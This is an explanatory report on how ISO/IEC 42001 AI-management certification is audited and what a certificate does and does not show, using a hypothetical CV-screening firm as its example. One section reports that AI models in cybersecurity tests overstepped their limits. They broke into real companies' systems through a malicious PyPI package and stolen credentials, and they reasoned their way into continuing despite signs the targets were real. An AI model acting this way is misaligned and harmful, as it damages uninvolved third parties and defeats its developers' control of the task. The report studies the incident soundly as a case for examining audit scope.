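ISO/IEC 17021-1 bars certification bodies from offering consultancy on management systems and from carrying out internal audits for the clients they certify. ISO/IEC 42006 extends the consultancy ban. A body that certifies Pinfold under ISO/IEC 42001 cannot also advise it on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or act as its external data protection officer. It also cannot carry out an internal audit for Pinfold and call it an "inspection" or "assessment".

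Certification bodies may still teach public courses, if they stick to generic and publicly available information. They may visit a client before the audit to establish the scope and the client's readiness, but cannot use the visit to justify a shorter audit. During the audit, they can point out opportunities for improvement but cannot recommend specific solutions. ISO/IEC 42006 also forbids them to outsource ISO/IEC 42001 audits to another organisation, although they can hire individual auditors on contract.

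These rules remove a second source of income that could make a certification body reluctant to criticise a client, although the client still pays the certification fee.

Certification bodies must also have insurance or an equivalent arrangement for personal injury, property damage and financial loss, with cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. This insurance relates to organisational failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 during certification, not to product liability. Turnover is a crude measure of the possible harm, because a small company like Pinfold may screen hundreds of thousands of applicants. A note in the standard partly addresses this by stating that the client's AI systems also affect the certification body's exposure.

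### How many days the audit takes

Certification bodies measure audit time in *auditor days*, each of which is one auditor's working day. Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 sets binding rules for calculating this time (ISO/IEC, 2025), and Annex B gives worked examples.

The calculation starts with the number of people involved in the AI life cycle. Sensiba, a firm that offers help with planning ISO/IEC 42001 audits, has published a table of starting values that it says come from ISO/IEC 42006. These are the values, in auditor days, for the two size bands that could apply to Pinfold:

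| Client's role | 16–25 people counted | 26–45 people counted |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | 7 | 8.5 |
| Developer, provider or user | 4.5 | 6 |
| Several roles at once | 9.5 | 11.5 |

Sensiba calls these figures estimates, so Pinfold should ask its certification body for the calculation under Annex A itself.

Pinfold has 40 employees, but they may not all count. Sensiba includes contractors and part-time staff, and converts the hours that people spend on AI into full-time equivalents. Say 14 engineers, the head of product and the compliance manager work on the tool full time. Eight support staff and two IT staff spend half their time on it, and five contractors each work two days a week. The count is

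14 + 1 + 1 + (10 × 0.5) + (5 × 0.4) = 23,

which puts Pinfold in the band for 16 to 25 people. If the certification body counted all 40 employees, it would use the band for 26 to 45.

Pinfold's role is also debatable. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes a producer as a company that designs and trains AI models, and a provider as one that offers AI systems to others. Pinfold licenses its language model from its developer, so on this description it is a provider. Sensiba defines producers more broadly, including companies that design, develop, test and deploy products that use AI, as Pinfold does. Pinfold is also a customer of the model's developer, which suggests using the row for several roles. But Sensiba says organisations can instead base their estimates on the "higher-value role". For a provider that is also a user, the estimate would then be 4.5 days with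 23 people or 6 days with 40.

The starting value for the same company could therefore be from 4.5 to 11.5 days. Certification bodies compete for clients, so one that wants to offer a low price has a reason to choose the smaller number. The main safeguard is that the certification body must record how it justified the time, and an accreditation body can inspect that record.

The certification body then adjusts the starting value. NSAI, the National Standards Authority of Ireland, applies percentage adjustments for factors such as regulated sectors, complex AI systems, sensitive uses and dependence on third parties. At least the last two would apply to Pinfold. If they added a hypothetical 20%, the starting value would rise from 11.5 days to 13.8. Accredia makes certification bodies responsible for choosing, based on risk, between two options outlined in Annex B.

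The total must include time for writing the report and for team discussion. Checking how the client has corrected a nonconformity can take extra time. Splitting the work between auditors shortens the visit but does not reduce the number of auditor days. European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, advised in September 2025 that two auditors who spend a whole day together auditing the same people normally count as one auditor day.

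### Stage 1: documents and readiness

In stage 1, the auditors check whether Pinfold has designed a management system that they can audit. They collect the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires and study the AI policy, the risk assessment and the choice of controls. The stage 1 visit usually lasts two days, according to the *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a certification body. LRQA also uses the visit to interview senior managers, confirm the scope and plan stage 2.

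Suppose the auditors find that Pinfold's impact assessment does not mention older applicants, although its risk register does. In the stage 1 report, they would say this could become a nonconformity in stage 2. Pinfold can fix it before stage 2, and the certification body must consider how much time it needs. If the gaps are serious, the certification body may postpone or cancel stage 2. It must review the stage 1 report before going ahead, and LRQA has someone independent do this.

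Stage 1 lets honest companies correct misunderstandings before those misunderstandings count against them. It also gives a company notice of what the auditors are likely to ask. Pinfold agrees the dates in advance, learns the auditors' names and can object to one of them.

### Stage 2: practice

In stage 2, the auditors check whether Pinfold does what its documents describe. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to use interviews, observation, and reviews of documents and records. It permits other methods, such as running CVs through the tool, but does not require them. LRQA's note mentions "functional testing", but mainly of controls, committees, risk assessment, and complaints handling.

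The auditors must also determine whether the management system is effective. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires them to determine whether the company has achieved its AI objectives. If one of Pinfold's objectives is a selection ratio of at least 0.8 between age groups, the auditors must check whether someone measured the ratio and whether the live tool achieved it. They also consider whether the management system can ensure that Pinfold meets its legal obligations, although ISO/IEC 17021-1 notes that a certification audit is not an audit of legal compliance.

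The certification body may do some or all of the audit remotely. It must first analyse the risks of doing so, and it must disclose any remote work in the audit report. It may also combine the audit with one for another standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001, if this does not reduce the audit's quality.

With the longest starting value and no adjustments, the auditors have 11.5 days. If stage 1 takes two days and they need another day and a half for the report and their own discussions, eight days remain for stage 2. They might spend two of those on development and testing, and the other six on senior management, risk and impact assessments, data, suppliers, complaints and internal audits.

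In two days, an auditor could interview three or four engineers, read the test plan and watch someone run the age test. She could also follow ten releases from the first proposed change to the final approval. She could not repeat a year of tests, read all the code or check thousands of past decisions about applicants. Another company supplies the language model, so she would probably see only the contract and the documents the supplier provides. By comparison, an audit at the lowest of the AI Assurance Levels for frontier developers takes at least a few weeks.

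### What a sample can miss

Suppose Pinfold released 60 versions last year and skipped the age test for three of them. The auditor picks ten releases at random. She misses the problem if all three faulty releases are among the 50 she doesn't look at, and the probability of that is

50/60 × 49/59 × 48/58 ≈ 0.57.

She would have to examine 38 of the 60 releases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that nobody tested. A good auditor would improve her chances by choosing the releases that followed a change to the supplier's model, but she would have to know enough about AI to see why those releases are risky.

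The rulebooks require the auditors to tell Pinfold at the closing meeting that they worked from a sample, and to include a disclaimer saying so in the audit report. LRQA also warns its clients that an audit may miss problems. The report belongs to the certification body and is normally confidential, so Pinfold's customers will not see the disclaimer unless someone shares it with them.

### Nonconformities and the decision

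Auditors must tie each nonconformity to a specific requirement and describe the evidence. They cannot soften a nonconformity by recording it as an opportunity for improvement. Pinfold must work out the cause and the solution itself, because auditors who did this would be acting as consultants.

LRQA defines a *major* nonconformity as the absence or failure of part of the management system, or a situation that raises significant doubt about whether the company can achieve its policy or meet its requirements. A *minor* one is a weakness that has not significantly affected the system. Pinfold would probably receive a minor nonconformity if it skipped the age test once because of a gap in the release checklist, and a major one if it listed the test as a necessary control but never ran it.

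Before it can issue a certificate, the certification body must verify that Pinfold has corrected every major nonconformity and dealt with the cause. If it cannot verify this within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For minor nonconformities, it only has to accept Pinfold's plan for fixing them, so a newly certified company may still have known weaknesses.

The auditors recommend a decision, but other people have to make it. ISO/IEC 42006 requires whoever reviews the audit report to meet much the same criteria as the auditors. The person who signs off the decision can have less specialist knowledge if someone else has done the review. Pinfold can appeal, and the people who handle the appeal must not have taken part in the audit or the decision.

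The certificate must identify the company, its location, the certification body and the edition of the standard. It also gives the start and expiry dates and a unique code, and describes the scope in terms of activities, products and services. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to identify the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on and to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Pinfold cannot put the certification mark on its software or imply that the tool has been certified.

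The reference to the Statement of Applicability matters because that document defines the scope of certification under ISO/IEC 42006. An employer could use the version number to ask Pinfold for the right document, but the certificate does not have to reproduce the document itself. The rulebooks also do not require a certificate to state how many days the audit took, which records the auditors sampled or what information the client withheld.

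### Keeping, renewing and losing a certificate

The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision, and later ones at least once every calendar year, except in recertification years. NSAI typically carries them out annually, while LRQA normally visits every six months. These audits always include internal audits, management reviews, complaints, earlier nonconformities and the company's use of the certification mark, but they do not have to cover the whole management system. For AI, the certification body must also adapt its surveillance to the risks of the client's systems.

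AI systems can change a lot in a year. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the client to report without delay anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet ISO/IEC 42001, such as a new owner, a wider scope or a major change in its processes. It does not specifically mention a new version of an AI model. Pinfold could argue that replacing its language model was routine because its procedures had stayed the same, and the auditors might not learn of the change until their next visit. They can audit at short notice or unannounced if they receive a complaint before then.

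When LRQA finds a major nonconformity during surveillance, it normally returns within three months, and treats this as the first step towards suspension. A certification body must suspend a certificate if the client persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or does not allow audits at the required frequency. The client can also request a suspension. The certificate is invalid while it is suspended. If Pinfold does not resolve the problem in time, usually within six months, the certification body must withdraw the certificate or remove the failing part of the business from the certificate's scope. After a withdrawal, Pinfold must stop using advertising that mentions the certificate.

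In the third year, the recertification audit covers the whole management system and its performance over the full cycle. If the certification body cannot finish the audit or verify the correction of a major nonconformity before the expiry date, the certificate lapses. The body can restore it within the next six months, provided the remaining work is complete. After that, Pinfold would need at least another stage 2 audit.

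### Accredited and unaccredited certificates

An unaccredited certification body has no accreditation body checking its work, so it could send one auditor with no AI experience to Pinfold for two days. The resulting certificate might look much like one based on 11.5 days of auditing.

To become accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 in Italy, a certification body first submits its procedures, checklists and staff qualifications to Accredia, which spends one person-day reviewing them. Accredia then assesses the body at its offices. This takes two person-days if the body is already accredited to certify other management systems, three if it is accredited only for other kinds of work, and four if it has no accreditation. Accredia also accompanies the body's auditors on a real audit. Afterwards, it visits the offices at least once a year and watches one more audit per accreditation cycle. It may increase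 these checks if, for example, the body issues many certificates or public tenders start to require them.

This is a useful but light check on competence and procedure. Accredia sees one audit in full before it grants accreditation and relies on records for the rest. NABCB likewise has the certification body list which of its documents addresses each clause, and assessors mark compliance as yes or no. The checklist doesn't establish whether auditors follow those documents with every client, so the accreditation body has to judge from a sample, as the auditor at Pinfold did.

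Accreditation also applies to particular standards. A certification body accredited for ISO 9001 has to extend its accreditation before it can issue accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so customers should check that the accreditation covers this standard. They can also ask the certification body, which must confirm under ISO/IEC 17021-1 whether a certificate is valid, which standard it relates to and what its scope is. In exceptional cases, the certified organization can ask the body to limit access to this information, for example for security reasons.

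### Accreditation in 2026

Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 began before the final text of ISO/IEC 42006 came out. Accredia ran pilot projects before then and based its circular partly on them. The Italian certification body CSQA has since announced that it issued the country's first certificate under Accredia's accreditation to SMI Group. In the United States, ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the requirements for certification bodies, along with one of ANAB's own rules. India's NABCB includes the clauses of ISO/IEC 42006 in its assessments.

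Japan adopted the 2025 text on 20 August 2026 as JSA's *JIS Q 42006* (2026). In Europe, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026) was open for public comment from 11 August to 10 October and still needs a formal vote. European accreditation bodies can apply the 2025 text before that vote, and Accredia already requires certification bodies to meet it. Common rules should make accredited certificates from different countries easier to compare, but certification bodies can still use their judgement in setting audit time and choosing which records to sample.

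## What a certificate does and does not show

Suppose Pinfold passes its audit and displays the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on its website. An employer who sees it may well conclude that the CV-screening tool is safe to use, in the sense that it treats applicants fairly and works roughly as the brochure promises. The certification body has not reached that conclusion. To get there from the certificate, the employer has to assume that:

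1. the certification body reported truthfully
2. Pinfold's staff follow the processes in its documents
3. those processes lead to better results
4. the certificate covers the tool she wants to buy
5. an improvement that certified companies show on average also applies to this tool

The argument works only if all five assumptions are true. If she is 90% sure of each one, given the ones before it, she can be only 59% (0.9⁵) sure that all five are true. At 80% each, the figure falls to 33%. The tool may still be safe if an assumption is false, but she would need another reason to think so.

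### Whether the certifier reports truthfully

Some of the best evidence on auditors whose clients pay them comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's environmental regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's air emissions and waste water, and reported the results to the plant and the regulator.

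The system already had safeguards, some stricter than those for certification bodies. Audit teams had to meet technical standards, renew their approval every two years and audit no more than 15 plants a year. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify firms that filed inaccurate reports. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. At that price, some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

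The study covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these audits. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
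- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their reports were more truthful under the new one. This suggests that the false reports were caused more by the terms of the work than by a few dishonest firms.

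In a summary of the study, Duflo and colleagues give separate figures for particulates, a harmful air pollutant. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when 59% actually did. So of every 100 plants, 93 had a clean report, and at least 52 of those 93, more than half, were over the limit.

Pinfold also chooses and pays its certification body. There are reasons to expect less false reporting than in Gujarat, where the regulator barely read the audits. An accreditation body checks some of a certification body's work, and a certification body with clients in many countries could lose a lot of business in a scandal. But leniency is harder to detect in a management-system audit. The Gujarat auditors had to write down a false number, which a second team could expose by measuring again. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor who wants to keep a client only has to call a major nonconformity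 minor or accept a weak test plan as adequate.

Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other sectors. They introduced the changes together, so they cannot separate the effects, although they argue that the parts depend on one another. Repeat measurements achieve little if auditors still win clients through a reputation for leniency, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the work. Accredited certification has only one of these parts, the outside check, and it is weak because auditors know when Accredia or its counterparts are watching them. A closer equivalent would be a second team that arrived unannounced at a random fifth of certified companies and repeated part of the audit.

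The experiment is a good reason to doubt that conflict-of-interest rules alone are enough, but it does not show how many ISO/IEC 42001 certificates are undeserved.

### Whether staff follow the documented processes

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *symbol-substance decoupling* for a certificate that misdescribes its holder. This can happen without anyone lying. For example, Pinfold's engineers might run the age test carefully in the month before the auditors arrive, then skip it when a large customer is waiting for a new feature.

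In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) studied facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management standard. They found that facilities with the same certificate differed in how well they had implemented the standard, and that those with high-quality implementation had better environmental performance than those with low-quality implementation.

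A company may also follow some parts of a standard seriously and others only for show. Cihon and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of reflection and partly to internal disagreement about whether the certificate matters. Some of the studies they reviewed found that companies with higher revenues tend to adopt standards more fully because they can afford to. This is a reason to be slightly more cautious about Pinfold, whose compliance manager may have several other jobs.

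They recommend that assessors return regularly and gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. A company that fails should also lose something, such as customers or reputation, although an assessment that is too burdensome will put off good companies as well as bad ones. ISO/IEC 42001 certification does some of this, since auditors come back every year, interview staff and watch them work. But they learn about most of the year from records the company wrote, and a language model can now produce plausible notes for a year of meetings in a few minutes. Auditors would do better to look for records that are harder to invent afterwards, such as server logs, supplier invoices and emails from customers.

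### Whether good processes improve results

Research on older standards is more favourable to certification than its critics sometimes suggest. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies in California. The adopters were far more likely to stay in business. Among the companies that survived, sales, employment and average earnings grew faster at adopters. Adopters' injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

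Those are real benefits for owners and employees, but none of them measures the quality of what the companies sold. Sales may have grown because the products got better, or because some customers buy only from certified suppliers.

Potoski and Prakash (2005) come closer to what the employer wants to know, because they measured harm to outsiders. *Covenants with Weak Swords* examined more than 3,000 US facilities regulated as major pollution sources under the Clean Air Act. Facilities certified to ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. The result held after the researchers accounted for each facility's past emissions and compliance record, and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification. ISO 14001 sets no emission limits, so this is evidence that a management-system standard can improve outcomes without requiring a specific level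 of performance. Cihon and colleagues cite other research linking ISO 14001 certification to real environmental practices, and those practices to better environmental performance. They report similar evidence for the ISO 9000 series.

None of these studies assigned certificates at random, whereas the Gujarat experiment randomly assigned auditors. Conscientious managers may both seek certification and run cleaner factories, and statistical controls can only adjust for differences researchers can measure. This is less of a problem for an employer, because if careful companies are more likely to get certified, the certificate is a useful sign of care even if the audit changed nothing. A government that wants to make certification compulsory has more reason to worry, since careless companies would then get certificates too and the certificate would lose much of its value as a sign of care.

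A company can also follow its processes faithfully and get poor results because they are the wrong processes, which Cihon and colleagues call *means-ends decoupling*. They describe three ways this can happen:

- The criteria may ignore local circumstances or go out of date. For example, a rule that requires a particular data set, chosen for its diversity, may hold companies back once a better one exists.
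- The criteria may solve one problem and worsen another. If Pinfold adjusts its tool to help older applicants, it could accidentally lower the scores of people returning from parental leave.
- Rigid criteria may stop a company from finding a better solution.

ISO/IEC 42001 avoids much rigidity by letting companies choose their own controls, but a company that does not understand its risks can choose badly.

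The evidence on pollution may also not apply well to AI. A factory manager who installs a filter has good reason to expect lower emissions. AI developers often do not know which change in training will make a model behave better, so a well-run process gives them less control over the result.

No study yet appears to compare how AI systems from certified and uncertified companies perform. The standard is only three years old, and few companies publish comparable data on errors or harm. The closest work is on methods for reading audit evidence. Surve and colleagues scored the audit answers of an invented company and also applied their method to a real accident. In October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then began to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath. It had lost track of her position, its control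 logic selected an unsafe manoeuvre, and remote staff could not intervene in time. Investigators also criticised how the company communicated and reported the incident.

The method sorts evidence by the part of the system it concerns and suggests where to do technical tests, but it does not replace those tests.

### Whether the certificate covers the system

The scope of certification is the easiest of the five assumptions to check, but people often mistake it. Salesforce's compliance page, *ISO 42001:2023*, describes a certificate that covers its AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI. A buyer of a different Salesforce product with AI features should ask whether the certificate includes it.

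Coverage can differ even between similar products. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight enterprise products against three audit programmes for security and privacy. Six products fall under all three, while ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents, fall under only two. ISO/IEC 42001 is not among the programmes. When OpenAI announced a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, it named its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu as the services covered. A table or list like these is much more useful to a buyer than a logo.

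Anthropic is a useful test case because it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and its models broke into outside companies' systems in 2026. Anthropic (2025) announced the certificate in January 2025, naming Schellman, which ANAB had accredited, as the certification body. The company described the certificate as independent validation of its framework for managing AI risks, and listed "rigorous testing and monitoring to verify systems behave as intended" among the framework's key elements.

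The certificate was probably in force when the break-ins happened. A normal three-year cycle would run until about the start of 2028. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) has an ISO/IEC 42001 entry created or renewed in October 2025, and Anthropic still cited the certificate on its Transparency Hub, a public account of its safety practices, on 23 July 2026. There is no sign of a suspension in between, though this evidence doesn't rule one out.

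The certificate's scope is less clear. Neither the announcement, the registry entry nor the Transparency Hub gives it, and Anthropic directs readers to its Trust Center for the certificate. In a help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work and the API, Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 among its credentials and refers users of its consumer products to another page. This suggests a scope built around the commercial products, but the article does not define the scope and leaves open whether the certificate covers tests of unreleased models.

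### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

Anthropic began to review its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the same day it updated the Transparency Hub. OpenAI had just disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. A week later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents found in a search of 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information.

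Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, which belonged to an outside company called Irregular, was connected to the internet. The two companies had misunderstood each other about this. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every connection before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

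Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository programmers use to install most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. In another exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

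In August, Anthropic found another break-in, which the original search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried it out in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity. These four incidents exclude one at the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

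These events do not show that the certificate was undeserved. If its scope covers only the commercial products, and the tests were not a significant process for those products, Schellman's auditors may have had no reason to examine Irregular's test environment. In that case, the mistake would be to assume that the certificate covers everything Anthropic does.

But testing a model before release could well be a significant process for a product that uses the model, and ISO/IEC 42006 does not let a company leave such processes out of scope. If the tests were in scope, several requirements would apply, including those on suppliers and on verification and validation. Auditors could ask whether Anthropic had considered that a test environment might be connected to the internet, who was responsible for checking, and what evidence it had kept. A bad answer could lead to a nonconformity. The break-ins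 alone would not, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to manage its risks, not to prevent every incident.

Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests, notified those affected, looked for similar cases, investigated the causes and set new requirements for its partners. This resembles what the standard requires after something goes wrong. A company could therefore meet ISO/IEC 42001 both before and after an incident like this one, in which its models broke into other companies' systems.

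The investigation also shows why corrective action for AI needs technical work. In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. A reviewer who looked only at procedures might have stopped there, since someone had left a connection open and it could be closed. Anthropic's researchers then reran the models from various points in the transcripts with altered evidence. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its environment was real, the model mostly behaved as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

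By September, Anthropic had changed its assessment and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had recklessly pursued their task even when this could cause harm. Tests before release had not revealed that the problem was this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and could not be solved within its intended limits. Anthropic also signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff.

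### From an average improvement to one system

Even a proven average benefit would tell the employer little about one product. Suppose certification improved companies' results by 0.21 standard deviations, the same size as the fall in pollution in Gujarat. Suppose also that the results of certified and uncertified companies follow normal distributions with the same spread. The probability that a certified company picked at random does better than an uncertified one is then

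Φ(d/√2),

where d is the average difference in standard deviations and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With d = 0.21, the probability is 56%, slightly better than a coin toss. A difference of a full standard deviation, which would be very large, gives 76%. A regulator responsible for thousands of companies might value a small average gain, but an employer who is buying one tool learns more by testing that tool.

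Systems from the same company can also differ a lot. Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. In it, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these figures, partly because the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their environment was simulated. A certificate for Anthropic's management system would be the same whichever of the three models a customer used.

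The company could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It suspects, with some evidence, that newer models do better because of changes in training. But if a developer with this much expertise and access cannot be sure which part of its process caused a fault, a visiting auditor has little chance of predicting a model's behaviour from that process.

The employer also has to distinguish "better" from "safe". A fall from 80% to 30% is a large improvement, but few people would want to give such a model unsupervised access to the internet. Similarly, Pinfold's new version appears to have narrowed the gap between older and younger applicants but not closed it.

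### The case for certificates

Defenders of certification can fairly reply that much of this criticism attacks a claim that ISO and IAF do not make. ISO and IAF tell buyers of ISO 9001-certified goods that the certificate does not cover the product. ISO/IEC 42001 certification assesses only whether an organisation has a working system for managing its AI within a stated scope.

That question is worth asking because outsiders cannot answer it themselves. Cihon and colleagues distinguish *credence attributes*, which outsiders can detect only through repeated observation or at great cost, from *Potemkin attributes*, which they cannot detect without inside information. Bias in Pinfold's tool is a credence attribute, but whether Pinfold tests each version before release is a Potemkin attribute. A certification body can check for that testing on the employer's behalf.

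Certification also makes responsibility easier to trace. Pinfold has to assign roles, get managers to accept the remaining risks and keep records. If the tool harms someone, a customer or court can ask who approved the release and what they knew at the time. The break-ins at Anthropic's test targets began with a misunderstanding between two companies about an internet connection. One of the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation and its partners divide responsibilities. A written division of duties would make it harder for each company to assume that the other had checked the connection, though it would not guarantee that either had.

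A certificate for the management system can also support certification of the product. ISO/IEC 17065 sets requirements for bodies that certify products, processes and services. A product scheme specifies what the product must do, how to test it and what happens after certification. For CV-screening tools, a scheme might work like this:

1. The scheme's owner sets requirements, such as a minimum ratio between groups' selection rates and resistance to hidden instructions.
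2. A competent laboratory tests a named version on CVs that the supplier has never seen.
3. The certification body examines how the supplier controls changes, using evidence from its ISO/IEC 42001 audit where relevant.
4. Someone who took no part in the evaluation decides whether to issue the certificate.
5. The certification body retests versions from live use and can suspend the certificate if one fails.

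Such a scheme would combine tests of the product with an audit of how the supplier manages changes. An existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would not let Pinfold skip the evaluation, because under ISO/IEC 17065 a certification body that relies on earlier results must take responsibility for them.

This would support the employer's conclusion better than either certificate alone. But people would have to agree on the pass marks that ISO/IEC 42001 leaves to each company, the supplier would usually still choose and pay the certification body, and frequent updates would make retesting expensive. It seems practical for a tool with one main job, like Pinfold's, but it would be much harder for a general-purpose chatbot, which people use for thousands of purposes.

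### What a buyer should ask for

The employer should start by asking for the certificate, not just the logo, and for the version of the Statement of Applicability it names. She should check that the scope includes the tool and that the certification body is accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and she should find out why Pinfold left out any controls. Pinfold may also be willing to share the audit report, which would show any open nonconformities and any work the auditors did remotely.

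She also needs evidence about the tool and some protection if it changes:

- **Test results for the version she will use.** These should include the method, the number of CVs, the limits Pinfold set in advance and who ran the tests. If the language model has changed since then, she should ask for new results.
- **A trial of her own.** She can run several hundred of her past applications through the tool, along with matched CVs that differ only in name or apparent age. This is fairly cheap and is the most direct evidence of how the tool would treat her applicants.
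- **An account of a recent failure.** Pinfold should be able to explain what went wrong, how it found out and what it changed. If it claims that nothing has gone wrong in two years, it is probably not looking very hard.
- **Notice of changes and incidents.** The contract should require Pinfold to tell her before it replaces the language model or adds a significant feature, and soon after it discovers a serious fault.
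- **The right to appoint an auditor.** She should be able to choose who examines the tool and to see the full report. Several customers could share the cost and pay from a common fund, which would bring the arrangement closer to the one that worked in Gujarat.

A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get all of this. She can at least ask for the scope and the latest test results, which Pinfold should have on file, and run her own trial before using the tool to reject anyone.

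## Other AI standards and how they compare

Pinfold's customers may ask for something other than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An American bank may ask how Pinfold uses the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency. A buyer of AI agents may ask for AIUC-1, and an employer in Singapore may prefer a test report from AI Verify. A buyer judging whether one of these can replace another needs to know what each examines, whether it sets requirements or gives guidance, who does the checking, who wrote it, and whether it contains numerical limits.

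### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary guidance for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. It divides risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and breaks them into 72 recommended outcomes.

Handling Pinfold's age problem, in which older applicants were selected at 0.71 times the rate of younger ones, would involve all four functions. Under *govern*, top managers decide how much risk of this kind the company will accept and make someone responsible for it. Under *map*, staff work out where employers use the tool, whom it affects and how it could go wrong. Under *measure*, the data scientist picks a metric, compares the age groups and records the result. Under *manage*, the company ranks the gap against its other risks, pays for a fix and decides whether to keep selling the tool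 in the meantime. *Govern* covers the whole organisation at every stage, while a company can apply the other three to a single system.

NIST's framework has no certificate or official auditor. NIST expects organisations to apply it "in varying degrees and capacities", so a company that says it follows the framework may have adopted all 72 outcomes or only a few. A customer can still ask which outcomes the company has adopted and request evidence.

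NIST has added to the framework without replacing it. Its Generative AI Profile of July 2024 identifies twelve risks and, by Dhiman's count, proposes more than two hundred actions. NIST released a concept note for another profile, this one on critical infrastructure, on 7 April 2026, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The same page describes version 1.0 as under revision, so a supplier that advertises compliance with "version 2.0" is citing a version NIST has not yet released. NIST now groups its AI work under the heading "Super intelligence", but its *Super intelligence* (2017) page, last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists the framework and the concept note.

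The revision is partly political, since in July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. ISO/IEC 42001, by contrast, requires companies to determine whether climate change is relevant to them. A company can satisfy both documents because NIST's framework forbids nothing. But a new US administration can change that framework faster than ISO's national member bodies could agree to change their standard.

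### IEEE 7000 and CertifAIEd

IEEE 7000-2021 is an engineering standard for products with or without AI. It sets out a process for identifying which human values a product may affect and turning them into requirements that engineers can build to and test.

Pinfold's team would first describe how employers will use the tool and whom it will affect, including applicants who never see it. The team would ask these people, or someone who can represent them, what matters to them, and then rank the answers. If fairness to older applicants ranked high, the team would record it as an ethical requirement and derive a testable requirement from it, such as the minimum ratio of 0.8 between age groups. It would also keep records that let a reader trace the ratio back to fairness to older applicants.

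The text uses "shall", so a company can fail to conform. But the company chooses the values and limits, and the outcome depends heavily on whom the team consults. If Pinfold spoke only to recruiters, speed might rank first. ISO and IEC adopted the text in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, so it is less of a rival to their own standards than it may appear from its separate number.

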